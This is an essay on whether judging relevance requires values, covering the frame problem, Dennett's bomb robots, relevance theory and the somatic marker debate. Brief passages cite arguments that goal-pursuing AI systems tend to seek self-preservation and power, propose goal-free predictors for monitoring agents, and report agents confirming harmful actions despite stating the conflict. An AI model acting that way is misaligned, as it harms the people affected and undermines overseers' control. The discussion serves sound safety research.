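# Whether judging what is relevant requires values: the case of AI agents

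## What does it mean to call a fact relevant, and what is the dispute?

A fact is relevant when it bears on another fact or on a decision. A person or machine making a decision considers only a few of the facts it knows or could find out. Philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers disagree about what it takes to select those facts well. Some hold that it requires values, a sense of which results would be good or bad, while others hold that knowing how the world works is enough.

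Suppose an AI agent has to send a refrigerated truck of vaccines to a clinic by either the coast road or the inland road. Before it chooses, the agent could find out whether a bridge on the coast road will close, whether rare birds are nesting beside that road, and when the driver's birthday is. Each inquiry takes a little time, so the agent has to decide which ones it should make.

Most people will say the bridge, an answer that takes both a forecast and a judgment. The forecast is that if the bridge closes, the truck will wait or turn back, and the vaccines may get warm. The judgment is that warm vaccines are a bad result. A good forecaster could make many other predictions about a closed bridge, such as that the café at the far end will sell fewer lunches. Those predictions may be just as reliable as the one about the vaccines, but the agent ignores them because nobody who sends vaccines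 to a clinic is asking about lunches.

The birds are a harder case. The agent can predict that a heavy truck may scare them off their nests, but that prediction doesn't settle whether it should spend a minute finding out if they are there. The clinic's manager might say no and a conservation officer would say yes, even if they agreed on every forecast. Even the birthday is relevant if the coast road gets the driver home in time for dinner and the employer cares about that.

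So choosing what to look into seems to require both predictions and a view of what matters. The dispute is about whether it does require both, whose view of what matters is needed, and in what sense the agent must hold that view.

### Two kinds of relevance

The word "relevant" covers two different relations. A fact A is *relevant to the world* when learning it changes the probability of at least one other fact B, so that P(B | A) ≠ P(B). This definition does not mention goals, and it is very easy to satisfy. For example, learning that it is the driver's birthday changes the probability that there is cake in the cab and that the driver's phone will ring on the way.

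A fact is *relevant to a goal* when learning it could change which option serves that goal best. The goal here is to deliver the vaccines cold, and the options are the two roads. News that the bridge will close is relevant because it could make the inland road the better choice. The fact about the cake is irrelevant because it couldn't change which road is better.

A fact that is relevant to a goal is also relevant to the world, because it can change the agent's choice only by changing the forecast of where some option leads. But a fact that is relevant to the world is often irrelevant to a given goal. Suppose the inland road is quicker even when the bridge is open. The bridge's closing still has large effects on the world, but it is no longer relevant to this goal because the agent would have gone inland anyway. Or suppose the roads are as they were before, but the goal changes to protecting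 wildlife. The nests now matter and the temperature of the cargo does not, though no probability has changed.

U.S. evidence law draws a similar distinction. Under Rule 401 in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact more or less probable, and if that fact is "of consequence in determining the action", meaning the lawsuit. The first condition is relevance to the world. The second depends on what the case is about, which no forecast can supply. The advisory committee's note on the rule describes relevancy as a relation between an item of evidence and a matter open to proof in the case, rather than an inherent characteristic of the item. The parallel with goals is not exact, because a fact relevant to a goal must be capable of changing the choice, while the rule admits background material such as charts and photographs even on points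 that nobody disputes.

Floridi (2007), in *Understanding Epistemic Relevance*, divides existing theories in much the same way. System-based theories analyse relevance in terms of topic or how one thing depends on another, while agent-oriented theories start from what a particular person needs to know. Floridi takes the agent-oriented approach and holds that no information is relevant in itself. In his simplest case, the departure time of the London train is relevant to Mary if she has asked for it. A question can thus partly serve as a goal, since it limits what counts as relevant before any forecasting begins. Floridi's terminology can mislead, because he calls the agent-oriented kind "epistemic relevance", whereas in the dispute about values "purely epistemic" refers to selection that involves no values.

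### Predictors and agents

A *predictive model* is a system trained or built to estimate what is likely, with no goal for what happens in the world. When asked about the bridge, it returns a probability of closure but has no preference for the bridge being open.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an *AI agent* as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. Interaction includes creating files, doing things on the web and handing work to other agents. The agent in the example looks things up and then gives the driver a route. It may well contain a predictive model, and if so, one can ask whether that model or another part of the agent picks out the facts worth checking.

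A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for someone. For the clinic, vaccines that arrive cold get a high number and vaccines that arrive warm get a low one. If whoever writes the function leaves out the birds, an agent that follows it has no reason to look for nests. A system can calculate with these numbers without caring how things turn out.

A *language model* is a program that learns from large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as writing, translating or summarising. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide its development into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from a huge amount of data. In post-training, its developers refine it, for instance by rewarding the outputs they want. Many of today's agents run on language models.

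Whether a language model is goal-directed is contested. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts a pre-trained language model among the systems that are not, because it does not act to push its environment towards a preferred state. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) are warier in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, because a model that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives. They propose a different kind of predictor, which would estimate how probable statements about the world are and would never be trained on the effects of its answers. They call it "disinterested" because it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. One part of the design, the Explainer, proposes statements that are relevant to a given query. If it works as they intend, it would judge relevance without having goals of its own.

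### Four readings of "value-laden"

Philosophers of science have argued for decades over which scientific choices are value-laden. In *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, Ward traces some of their disagreements to different senses of "value-laden". A choice may be justified by non-epistemic values such as health, money or fairness, motivated by them, causally influenced by them, or it may promote or harm them. Two authors who disagree about whether a choice is value-laden can therefore both be right, if they are using different senses. The dispute about relevance needs its own set of senses because the judge may be a machine, and we can't assume that a machine has motives.

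On the mildest reading, relevance is *goal-relative*, meaning that what counts as relevant depends on some goal, whoever holds it. The nests are relevant to protecting birds and irrelevant to keeping vaccines cold. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses a definition of this type, in which an observation or a piece of knowledge is relevant if the system cannot achieve its mission goal without it. The Alignment Forum's entry *value laden* calls a category value-laden if an agent could not reliably work it out without knowing a lot about human goals and desires. This definition concerns information about goals, which something could hold without having any goals itself, as a library could.

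Another claim is that judgments of relevance are *value-shaped*, meaning that the selections a system makes reflect the values of its makers or of the people whose data it learned from. An agent that learned from the records of a haulage firm that never checked for nests will probably not check for them either. This claim concerns where a system's habits come from, whereas goal-relativity concerns what relevance is, so a person can accept one and reject the other. If an agent chose its inquiries at random, which of them were relevant would still depend on the goal, but the choices would not reflect anyone's values.

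On a stronger reading, the system that judges relevance must itself be *goal-directed*, meaning that it pursues goals. On this view, the agent looks into the bridge because it is trying to deliver vaccines, and a system that was not trying to do anything would have no reason to look into one thing rather than another. Showing that a system is value-shaped does not show that it is goal-directed. A road atlas reflects its publisher's opinion of which roads are worth including, but the atlas pursues no goals. In Ward's example, Keira wants to save money, so she hands her son Randall a list of the ten cheapest dogs at the shelter, and he picks the cutest. Her frugality shaped his choice, but saving money was not one of his goals.

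The strongest reading is *caring*, which requires that outcomes matter to the judge itself, through feeling or through a stake of its own. A human dispatcher who would lie awake over a spoiled shipment meets this condition, but a program that only scores the shipment may not. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) describes an imaginary factory robot that welds panels to car doors and fits the doors to cars. The robot learns that these are its goals, and a finished door has importance in light of them, while a damaged engine has none. Yet the paper describes the robot as discovering its goals "only in the cold sense". Anyone who accepts that description accepts that a judge can be goal-directed without caring.

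Others think the cold sense is not enough. According to *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), nothing is intrinsically relevant to an algorithm because, unlike a living thing, it does not produce and maintain itself. The paper connects this to the frame problem of how a system with limited time finds the facts that bear on its situation without examining all the others.

The readings are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, but a stronger reading does not always entail the weaker ones. For example, an agent might pursue goals that none of its makers hold. It would then be goal-directed even though its makers' values had rather little influence on it.

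The opposing view is usually called "purely epistemic." *Epistemic* means having to do with knowledge, so the name suggests that judging relevance takes only knowledge. People who use the phrase are committed to different claims depending on which reading they deny.

| Reading denied | What "purely epistemic" then means | What follows for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-relative | Some facts are relevant whatever anyone wants | The bridge deserves a check even if nobody wants anything delivered |
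| Value-shaped | The selections carry no trace of what the makers, or the people behind the data, valued | Two firms with opposite priorities could each train an agent and get the same list of checks |
| Goal-directed | A system that pursues nothing could make the selection | A forecaster that knows the clinic's goal, and does not share it, could supply the right list |
| Caring | A system could make the selection with nothing felt and nothing at stake | The agent could check the right things without minding whether the vaccines spoil |

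Denying that relevance depends on goals is a much bolder claim than denying that the judge must care. Someone who calls relevance judgment value-laden, meaning goal-relative, can therefore agree completely with someone who calls it purely epistemic, meaning that the judge needs no goals. The design that Bengio and colleagues propose is compatible with both statements, because other people's goals can enter through the queries that reach the Predictor from outside or through the guardrail that screens proposed actions for specific harms. The design would fail if someone proved that whatever picks out relevant statements must have goals or a stake of its own.

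### Why the answer matters

The dispute matters partly because of safety. Bengio and colleagues cite theoretical arguments that a sufficiently capable system pursuing almost any goal will tend to acquire subgoals such as self-preservation and power, because these are useful for nearly everything. If a system without goals can judge which facts are relevant, people could use it to advise them or monitor agents while avoiding that danger. If judging relevance requires pursuing goals, the adviser would need goals too and would pose the same danger. And if judging relevance requires caring, a program that feels nothing and has nothing to lose could not do it properly, however well it forecast.

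Replacing the agent's values with rules such as "do not delay medical goods" and "do not disturb protected wildlife" does not avoid the question, because someone must still find the facts to which the rules apply. The agent will apply the wildlife rule only if it thinks to ask about nests, and the rule does not mention this road or this month.

Broader wording does not remove the difficulty. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer and, in one condition, added an instruction to consider the safety, security, privacy, reliability, feasibility and ethical implications of their actions.

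That instruction covers the bridge, the birds and, through privacy, even opening a personnel file to read the driver's birthday. But the agent has to make each of those connections itself.

AI agents do not reliably judge what is relevant. *SEAM* (2026) reports that when computer-use agents ran without step-by-step reasoning, 98.8% of the runs that ended in harm contained no mention of the fact that made the action harmful. Agents that did reason step by step could state the conflict and still confirm the action, which is a different fault from failing to see what was relevant.

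## What does the frame problem show about judging relevance?

An agent can know the fact that makes its action harmful and still fail to use it. AI researchers ran into this failure decades before language models, when they tried to build robots that plan by logic. It is part of the frame problem, the difficulty of finding the relevant facts in time. The frame problem matters to the dispute about values because even a system that forecasts perfectly could have it.

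### A question in logic

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. Their question was narrower than how to judge relevance. They asked how to state in logic what an action changes without also having to state everything it leaves unchanged.

*The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difficulty with two rules. If you paint an object a certain colour, it has that colour. If you move an object to a certain place, it is in that place. Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden. But the two rules prove only that the object is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

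The obvious repair is to add frame axioms, which are statements such as "moving an object leaves its colour as it was". M actions and N properties require nearly M × N axioms, so a robot with 100 actions in a world of 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000. A blanket rule that blue things stay blue would be shorter, but Dennett points out in *Cognitive Wheels* that it is false, because someone may paint them red.

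Logicians solved this version by assuming by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that it changes it. Classical logic can't express this rule, because adding a premise never removes an earlier conclusion. But if the object fell into a pot of red paint on its way to the garden, the conclusion that it is still blue must be withdrawn. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel earlier conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is now more or less solved.

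Nothing so far involves goals, because moving an object changes the same facts whoever moves it and for whatever reason. Under the default rule, a robot keeps its old beliefs unless it has evidence of change, but the rule doesn't specify where to look for that evidence. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard will update its record of where the cup is, but if a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. In the late 1970s and 1980s, philosophers took up the wider question of how a robot could know that it had finished updating, and this is mostly what they now mean by the frame problem.

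### Dennett's three robots

Dennett introduces the wider problem with a story. A robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room, and a time bomb that will soon go off is on the same wagon.

The first robot, R1, works out that pulling the wagon from the room will bring the battery out. It pulls the wagon, and the bomb comes too. R1 had the information that the bomb was on the wagon but did not infer that its plan would bring the bomb out as well, so giving it more facts would not have helped.

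So the designers build R1D1, which deduces a plan's side effects as well as its intended ones. It proves that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon. R1D1's logic is correct, but any plan has endless true consequences, and nothing leads the robot to consider the one about the bomb early. A faster processor would only let it work through more consequences in the same time.

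The designers then give R2D1 a method for labelling each implication as relevant or irrelevant to its project and instruct it to ignore the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers shout at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications that it has found irrelevant and put on a list, and then the bomb goes off.

R2D1 may have labeled every implication correctly, but it labels an implication only after deriving it, so ignoring a fact takes as much time as considering it. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who describes the same fault in logical systems. Minsky says that a system given axioms about relevance still produces all the unwanted theorems, and then also produces statements that they are irrelevant. Dennett concludes that an agent needs to leave most of what it knows unexamined, and to do so reliably in many different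 circumstances.

R2D1 also bears on the dispute over values because it has a goal. Its designers built it to rescue the battery, and its labels mark what is relevant to that task. It even has something to lose, since the battery is its energy supply. It still fails, so having a goal is not enough to solve the frame problem. The story doesn't show whether a goal is necessary, because all three robots have one.

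Even an agent that forecasts well must still work out which forecasts are relevant. Dennett asks the reader to suppose that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect. It assigns a probability of 0.7864 to the wheels making an audible noise, 0.999996 to there being no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon. R1D1 still has to pick out the prediction about the bomb, and sorting by probability would rank the one about elephants above it.

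Dennett's diagnosis concerns how this robot stores its knowledge, and he doesn't say that it lacks values. He is arguing that the frame problem differs from the problem of induction, which is about what to believe on the evidence one has. The robot's project already makes the bomb matter, so the harm that sets the bomb apart from the elephants doesn't show that the robot lacks values. It lacks a quick way to get from its project to the fact about the bomb.

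### Could the designers limit what the robot considers?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thinking can't be restricted to a fixed set of topics, which counts against giving the robot a short list of permitted ones, such as wagons, rooms and explosives. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, contrasts thinking with perception, which he thinks is fast partly because each perceptual system draws on a restricted store of information. His best evidence is the persistence of illusions. In the Müller-Lyer figure, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, and the lines still look unequal after you learn that they are the same length, because that knowledge doesn't reach the visual system.

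Thinking can use anything the thinker knows. Fodor calls it "unencapsulated" and compares it to scientific discovery, where a result in one field may turn out to bear on a question in another. The same is true on a small scale of delivering vaccines. Football fixtures are usually irrelevant to refrigerated trucks, but a match can fill the inland road with supporters' coaches. An agent that could not consider football would be quicker on most days but would deliver late on the day of such a match.

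Fodor concluded that there is no limit fixed in advance on what could be relevant. He called the resulting difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking" and regarded it as a fundamental barrier to explaining thought as computation.

Any fact may turn out to bear on any other, but it doesn't follow that a thinker has to consult them all. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, give the example of inviting Granny to dinner. You decide on osso bucco because she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in it. You also know that she once complained that good veal was impossible to find, but this doesn't come to mind. Your choice is reasonable even though you considered only part of the relevant evidence, and Sperber and Wilson hold that nobody ever considers all of it. If they are right, Fodor was asking for an explanation of something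 people don't do. We still need to explain why the parts people do consider are so often the right ones.

Unrestricted access to information doesn't have to be slow. A search engine that has indexed several billion pages beforehand can find every one that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second. But someone had to type in "banana" and "mandolin". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that the real difficulty is explaining how a system could work out for itself what to look up.

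### Which situation is this?

Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, divides the frame problem in two. The *intra-context* problem is how a mechanical system can act appropriately and flexibly within a given context. The *inter-context* problem is how it can do so when new contexts keep arising and nobody can list them beforehand. Ransom, in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, restates the inter-context problem as how to find out which context one is in. In her example, whether it is relevant that a fridge has no milk depends on whether the owner is at the supermarket, has money with her, or is about to go on holiday. If an earthquake strikes while she is in the supermarket, the milk stops being relevant at once.

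A puzzle that Dennett takes from McCarthy shows how much relevance depends on context. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. Nothing in the puzzle rules out a bridge. Bridges are irrelevant to a person who recognises this as a puzzle, but someone who really had to make the crossing should look for one first.

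In the 1970s AI researchers made some progress on getting programs to act within a context. Roger Schank wrote "scripts" for stereotyped situations such as eating in a restaurant, and Minsky proposed similar structures called frames, using a birthday party as his example. A program with the restaurant script has a ready-made set of things to expect and pay attention to. But as Dreyfus objects in *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language*, the program must still determine which script applies.

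If a program uses further rules to choose a script, it must determine which of those rules apply, and so on. Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, Dreyfus imagines a program analysing a picture. To pick out two dots as eyes, it must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must have separated features such as shape and hair from shadows and highlights, which it can do only in a broader context where faces are to be expected, such as a home. It must also recognise that context as social rather than meteorological, or it might attend to the clouds instead of the people.

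Ransom thinks the regress presumably stops somewhere, but adds that this is little comfort if the agent runs out of time first. The argument's starting point is more vulnerable. Dreyfus is criticising programs that begin with data stripped of context and then add the context by rule, so a system that works differently might never enter the regress.

Wheeler's example of such a system is Barbara Webb's robot model of a female cricket, which finds a mate by following the male's song. The eardrum nearer the singer vibrates more strongly, and the cricket turns towards that side. Two nerve cells connect the ears to the motor system, and their timing matches the rhythm of the male's song, so other sounds don't produce the right movements. The cricket never has to classify a noise as irrelevant. It does what R2D1 could not, though only for one task. Wheeler grants that a collection of such mechanisms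 would not explain how an agent copes with open-ended new contexts. He looks for that explanation in networks whose parts continually alter one another's workings, but describes the evidence as far from decisive. Language models don't apply rules to a list of stored sentences either, so Dreyfus's regress alone can't establish how well they pick out what is relevant, and one has to test them.

A system that never acts has the frame problem too. Ransom notes that the problem affects the question "what should I believe?" as much as "what should I do?" A model predicting whether a bridge will close has to select evidence from weather reports, maintenance schedules, football fixtures and everything else on record. It has to select because its time is limited, whether or not it has any preference about the bridge. So if selecting evidence requires values, even pure prediction requires them.

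### From the frame problem to values

The robots and the regress suggest an argument that judging relevance does require values:

1. A bounded agent, meaning one with limited time and computing power, cannot examine every fact it knows or could find out.
2. It therefore needs a filter that removes most facts before it evaluates them.
3. A filter needs a ranking of facts by how much they deserve attention.
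4. A ranking of what deserves attention is a valuation.
5. Therefore a bounded agent cannot judge relevance without values.

It is hard to deny that a bounded agent cannot examine everything, at least in an open world. Dennett mentions an exception, an early version of the robot Shakey, which could get by with considering every frame axiom because its surroundings were so simple. For an agent on public roads or the internet, there are too many facts to examine, and their consequences are endless.

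R2D1's failure illustrates the need for a filter that works before evaluation. Wheeler raises an objection taken from the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson. If the agent retrieves a fact and then decides whether it is relevant, it repeats R2D1's mistake. If it has to decide before retrieving the fact, it seems to have no basis for deciding, and the result looks like paralysis. Sperber and Wilson suggest that the mind goes by effort, starting with whatever is easiest to notice and recall. This can work because evolution and learning have linked ease to relevance. People notice sudden noises more than constant ones, and seeing a snake brings beliefs about snakes to mind. The mind then continues a line of thought only as long as it produces results. So an agent can filter without examining what it leaves out, provided that earlier experience has arranged its memory well. Like people,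 it will sometimes leave out the wrong things.

The claim that a filter needs a ranking is less secure. Webb's cricket filters sounds without comparing them. Calling this a ranking with two grades, the male's song and everything else, would reduce "ranking" to letting some things through. An agent could also filter at random, which involves no ranking, but it would filter badly. Wheeler makes a similar point about fixed limits on memory and attention. They reduce what the agent considers, but there is no reason why the facts they cut should be the irrelevant ones. So the claim is plausible for an agent that has to select well in many different contexts. Something in such an agent has to favour some facts over others, even without an explicit ordered list.

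The weak step is the last premise, that a ranking of what deserves attention is a valuation. The word "deserves" makes this sound true by definition. A program that forecasts journey times can rank facts for attention without any information about whether it is good or bad for a truck to be late. It records how much each kind of information has improved its past forecasts, and when time is short it consults the kinds with the best record. Bridge notices come near the top and drivers' birthdays near the bottom.

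Sperber and Wilson describe a ranking of this sort for people. In their theory, information is more relevant the more it allows someone to form or revise beliefs, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. They imagine a lottery with prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. "You have won $500" is more relevant than "You have won $10, $500, or $1,000", because it has all the same effects on your beliefs and more. It is also more relevant than a logically equivalent sentence that expresses the same news using a clause about the square root of 2207, because that sentence takes longer to work out. The ranking would be the same if you had no use for money.

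Sperber and Wilson call relevance a kind of cognitive *utility*, which weighs benefits against effort. A defender of the argument can say that this already involves values, because it treats true belief as worth having and effort as worth saving. But these are epistemic values, which the "purely epistemic" side can accept. Sperber and Wilson describe Fodor's conception of rationality as "a purely epistemic matter: the only utility is truth". If the argument shows only that a system judging relevance must favour accuracy over error, it does not show that the system needs any view about vaccines or birds.

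The better reply for the value-laden side is that ranking information by predictive success requires someone to choose what to predict. The journey-time program ranks bridge notices highly because someone set it to forecast journey times. If it were set to forecast how many chicks will hatch beside the coast road, it would rank the nests highest, using the same method and perhaps the same data. The ranking depends on the choice of what to predict, so it is no more neutral than that choice.

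A program that tried to avoid the choice by predicting everything would still need a way to count its successes, and an example from Fodor shows how easily such a count can mislead. Fodor calls any particle in the universe a *fridgeon* whenever his fridge is switched on. A program that correctly predicts whether the fridge is on has therefore also made a correct prediction about every particle. If each fact counts equally, the state of Fodor's fridge may well be the most important thing to know about the universe.

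As Dreyfus (1972) reports in *What Computers Can't Do*, the physicist Satosi Watanabe argued that judgments of similarity also depend on values. He claimed that any two objects have the same number of predicates in common. On his view, two swans seem more alike than a swan and a truck only because some predicates seem more important to us than others, and what we find important depends on our system of values.

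The epistemic side can use Sperber and Wilson's answer to the fridgeons. They say that once you have inferred that a particle is a fridgeon, nothing further follows, whereas if you learn that some food is refrigerated, you can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and then draw further inferences from that. A system could therefore weight facts by how much follows from them, without considering what anyone wants. But Sperber and Wilson admit that some bad theories, such as astrology, are also rich in inferences. To explain why minds mostly use better ones, they say that cognition serves its biological function through roughly true theories, which give the organism some control over "specific aspects of its environment". Astrology's falsity explains what is wrong with it, but to explain why the organism has theories about food and predators and none about the arrangement of pebbles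 on a beach, one has to mention what the organism needs.

So the argument supports the goal-relative reading. A bounded system has to favour some facts over others, and which ones it should favour depends on the purpose of the selection. That purpose need not be practical, since it can be to answer a question, and it need not be the system's own. It is still an open question whether all possible questions could be weighted without relying on a purpose, but neither past accuracy nor richness of inference provides such a weighting by itself.

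The argument also gives some support to the value-shaped reading. When people build the filter, someone chooses what it will predict, usually based on what they care about. A firm sets its program to forecast journey times because late trucks cost it money. But this is a fact about how people come to build programs. An engineer could pick the target at random, and the filter would forecast it just as well.

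The frame problem does not establish the goal-directed reading. The journey-time program needs a target, which someone else can set. A program that selects evidence in order to forecast accurately does pursue a goal, accuracy, in a thin sense. But it could pursue that goal entirely through its own answers, without trying to change anything on the road, and the danger that makes people want predictors without goals comes from systems that try to change the world.

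None of the premises involves caring, in the sense of feeling or having a stake of one's own. Dreyfus would say this is their flaw. In *What Computers Can't Do* he rejects the suggestion that programmers could solve the problem of large databases by giving the computer a utility function along with the facts. One reason is that explicit objectives had not been enough even for simple problem-solving programs, whose programmers had to slip in their own sense of which operations were important. He also thinks that a table of values has to be specific in advance, whereas human concerns become only as specific as the situation demands.

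R2D1 partly supports him, since it had an objective and still could not find the bomb in time. But showing that goals are not enough does not show that caring is what is missing. R2D1 might have needed only a better-organised memory, and even a robot terrified of the bomb would have had to notice that the bomb was on the wagon. Those who think an agent needs emotion to filter out irrelevant facts need to show how a feeling could pick out the right fact before the agent has examined it.

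## Must an agent have feelings or something at stake to tell what is relevant?

R2D1, the robot that went on labelling implications until the bomb exploded, had a goal but no fear. A person in its place would have thought of the bomb at once. Several philosophers and neuroscientists think this is because feelings direct a person's attention before any reasoning starts. Others hold that facts are relevant only to a being that has to keep itself alive. If either view is right, the caring reading is true, and outcomes must matter to whoever judges what is relevant.

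Studies of brain damage and card games can show what feelings do for people, but not whether something without feelings could do the same job another way. So a question for each argument is whether it shows that judging relevance requires caring, or only that animals do it by caring.

### How a feeling could shorten a search

In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), the philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed that people use emotions to get around the frame problem. An agent that reasons about each fact before ignoring it repeats R2D1's mistake. De Sousa argued that emotions control "the salience of features of perception and reasoning" (quoted in Majeed, *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*), or how strongly those features draw attention. A frightened person notices the exits without having to consider the wallpaper and reject it.

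On Fodor's account, perception is fast partly because it is isolated from a person's other knowledge. De Sousa thinks emotions temporarily imitate this isolation. Fear, for example, limits which information a person takes into account and which options they weigh for as long as it lasts.

Feelings would not help an agent tell what is relevant if they responded to things at random. According to de Sousa, people learn what to feel from *paradigm scenarios*, which pair a typical situation with the normal response to it. Children meet these scenarios first in daily life and later in stories and art. Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, gives the example of a pilot who sees a red warning light on the dashboard and is terrified at once. Nobody is born afraid of red lights, but training has tied this one to a much older response, and the pilot attends to it without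 first comparing it with everything else in the cockpit.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio reached a similar view by studying patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. He reports that such patients may have been intelligent, creative and successful before the damage, and that afterwards they keep most of their intellect but make very poor decisions about their own lives and their dealings with other people.

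Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis*. A somatic marker is a feeling, or the bodily state behind it, that learning has attached to a predicted outcome. When someone foresees that an option will lead to an outcome with a bad marker, the marker works as an alarm and the person drops the option. A good marker encourages the person to choose it. Markers may work without the person noticing them. On this view, the patients can still foresee outcomes, but they have lost the feelings that would mark those outcomes as good or bad.

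Dylan Evans applies the idea to searching. The search covers a tree whose first branches are the possible actions. Each splits into its consequences, and those split into further consequences, with no natural end. A searcher needs a strategy for choosing which branch to explore next and a test for when to stop, and Evans thinks emotions supply both. For example, a dispatcher who once lost a shipment at a closed bridge on the coast road will feel uneasy when considering that route. The dispatcher will check the bridge first and stop checking when the unease has gone.

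Ransom points out that Evans doesn't explain how emotions choose which branch to explore. The obvious rule, to explore whichever option arouses the strongest feeling, works only for options the agent has already met or thought through, because it would have no feeling about any others before looking at their consequences. The dispatcher's unease can guide the search because the bridge has closed before. A danger the dispatcher had never met or imagined would arouse no feeling, so the search would need some other guide.

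### What the gambling task found

Damasio's group designed the Iowa gambling task to measure the patients' difficulty in the laboratory. A player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks, trying to win as much as possible. Every card wins something, but some also carry a loss. The game ends after 100 cards, though players don't know this in advance. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists the payoffs for the first ten cards of each deck.

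| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in the first ten cards | Net result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 each | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

The decks with the bigger prizes therefore lose $25 a card on average, and the modest ones gain $25.

For *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Damasio's group had healthy people and patients play the game. The experimenters recorded skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, and interrupted the game at intervals to ask what the players knew. Before the healthy players could say which decks were which, they began to sweat when about to choose from a bad deck and began to prefer the good ones. The patients never sweated in anticipation and kept choosing the bad decks, even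 though some had worked out which decks were bad.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) report in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that healthy players, on average, had a hunch about the decks from around the 50th card and a clear understanding from around the 80th. If feelings were already guiding their choices by then, feelings can respond to a pattern that the player hasn't consciously noticed.

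Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players had known more than they said. The original experimenters had asked them to tell everything they knew and felt about the game, and people answering such broad questions may leave out whatever they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland had 20 students play with the original questions and another 20 with a detailed questionnaire. It asked students to rate each deck, estimate its average result, and name the deck they would choose if they had to stay with one for the rest of the game.

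When first questioned, after 20 cards, most of the students given the questionnaire could already identify one of the two decks that had paid them best so far. More of them could name a good deck than chose from one. Almost everyone who chose well could also give figures that would justify the choice. One student's figures didn't, but she could describe in words what was wrong with the bad decks.

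This weakens the claim that feelings guide people before knowledge does, but doesn't disprove it. Maia and McClelland didn't measure skin conductance, and they grant that players who can report a fact when asked may not have used it when they chose. They also defined a good choice by each player's own results so far, whereas the original study counted the $50 decks as good throughout. Maia and McClelland (2005) therefore reanalyzed their data using the original definition. By the 50th card, about when players in the original study were said to have their first hunches, at least 80% of Maia and McClelland's players knew that the $50 decks were the good ones.

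Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis never depended on the timing. The hypothesis is that emotional signals help people decide, whatever they consciously know. Its main support comes from the patients, who can know which decks are bad and choose them anyway. Bechara and colleagues also argued that if knowledge makes healthy players sweat, the patients who had that knowledge should have sweated too, but they didn't.

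Maia and McClelland suggest that the patients may instead have trouble dropping a response that has stopped paying. The bad decks look best at the start, because deck B repeatedly pays $100 before its one huge loss. Rolls and colleagues had earlier asked patients with similar damage to touch one pattern on a screen and leave another alone. When the experimenters swapped the rewards, the patients could say that the rule had changed but carried on as before. Fellows and Farah then reordered the cards in the gambling task so that the bad decks no longer started well, and patients did about as well as healthy players. If a lack of markers had caused the patients' poor play, they should have done badly in that version too.

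Bechara and colleagues answer that dropping a habit takes an emotional stop signal, which would itself be a somatic marker. They add that the patients, like healthy players, leave a bad deck after a loss, but go back to it sooner and more often. Maia and McClelland accept that the region damaged in these patients normally sends some signal, but doubt that it goes through the body. Their reasons are that the region connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that could guide the choice of action, and that damage to the connected parts of the striatum causes the same difficulty. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* similarly objects that the route through the body looks unnecessary in Damasio's example of a squirrel that sees a cat, feels a bodily jolt and runs.

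The sweating is also hard to interpret. In the standard game, the bad decks have both the worst and the most variable results. Tomb and colleagues built a version in which the good decks were more variable. Players still preferred the good decks but now sweated more before choosing from them. Bechara and colleagues suggested that this sweat reflected a good feeling. That is possible, but then players need something besides the sweat to tell whether a deck is good or bad.

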